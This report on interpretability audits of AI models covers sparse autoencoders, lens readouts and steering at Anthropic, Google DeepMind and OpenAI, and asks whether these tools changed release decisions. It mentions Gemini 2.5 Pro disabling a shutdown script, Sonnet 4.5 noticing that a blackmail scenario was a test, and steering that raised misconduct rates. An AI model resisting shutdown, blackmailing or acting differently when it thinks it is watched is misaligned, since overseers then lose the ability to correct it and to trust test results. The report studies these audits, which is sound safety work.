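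Researchers still use dictionaries in this work. Gurnee and colleagues used SAEs and transcoders to check their claims, and found that at most about 15% of an SAE's latents align with concepts the lens can name. The lens also improved the label of one latent. That latent's strongest examples were technical prose, but its lens words were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing the latent reduced how often Sonnet 4.5 called the blackmail scenario a test, from 28 of 50 answers to 10 of 50. In June 2026 Anthropic also published early work on SAEs that average activity over a whole turn of a conversation.

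### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's closest published equivalents to these audits are its probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini and its study of why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script. The study relied on the model's written reasoning. The company has also been less open than Anthropic about its safety tests. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the card's 150 pages with Google's brief overview of tests for Gemini 3 Pro, which often left out the results. He adds that Anthropic also withheld some results.

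OpenAI's two large interpretability projects, the GPT-4 autoencoder and the weight-sparse transformers, were research rather than checks on a model awaiting release. The company has placed interpretability researchers within Safety Systems, where they could do such checks, but a job advertisement doesn't show that they do. Anthropic is therefore prominent in this record partly because of how much it publishes.

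### Did the tools change a decision?

Anthropic documented these findings and released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. There appears to be no public case in which a latent, a steering experiment or a lens readout stopped or delayed a release, though companies may fix problems found this way during training and never describe them. The findings did lead Anthropic to qualify its claims about test results, and they strengthened its case for more realistic tests.

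Earlier investment plausibly made even this possible. The auditors could rank a million latents by how much they had changed because Anthropic already knew how to train a dictionary on a production model. The same dictionary supplied the random directions for the control. Anthropic also had experienced staff and tools for recording and changing activations inside its own models. Mateusz Piotrowski, who helped develop the open circuit-tracing library, wrote the first version of the J-lens with Wes Gurnee.

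But simple methods could have produced the main result. In the simulated scenarios, a direction from the SAE and a direction from a pair of short sentences each increased several kinds of misconduct at once. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's pragmatic strategy, credits the rise from 0% to 8% to "nothing more than activation steering". The SAE wasn't needed to find the problem either, since Sonnet 4.5 wrote in most of its answers that it was being tested. An SAE would have a clearer advantage with a problem that a model never mentions, but none of the published audits clearly contains such a case.

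The results also fall well short of Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Most of these experiments measured the effects of one known problem, and none estimated how many others the auditors missed. Gurnee and colleagues write that they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring lens readouts would be enough, or that every sophisticated plan must appear in them. Another auditing game could estimate how many problems auditors miss if it included several hidden flaws, some models with no flaw, and teams that had only simple probes and steering vectors competing against teams with dictionaries.
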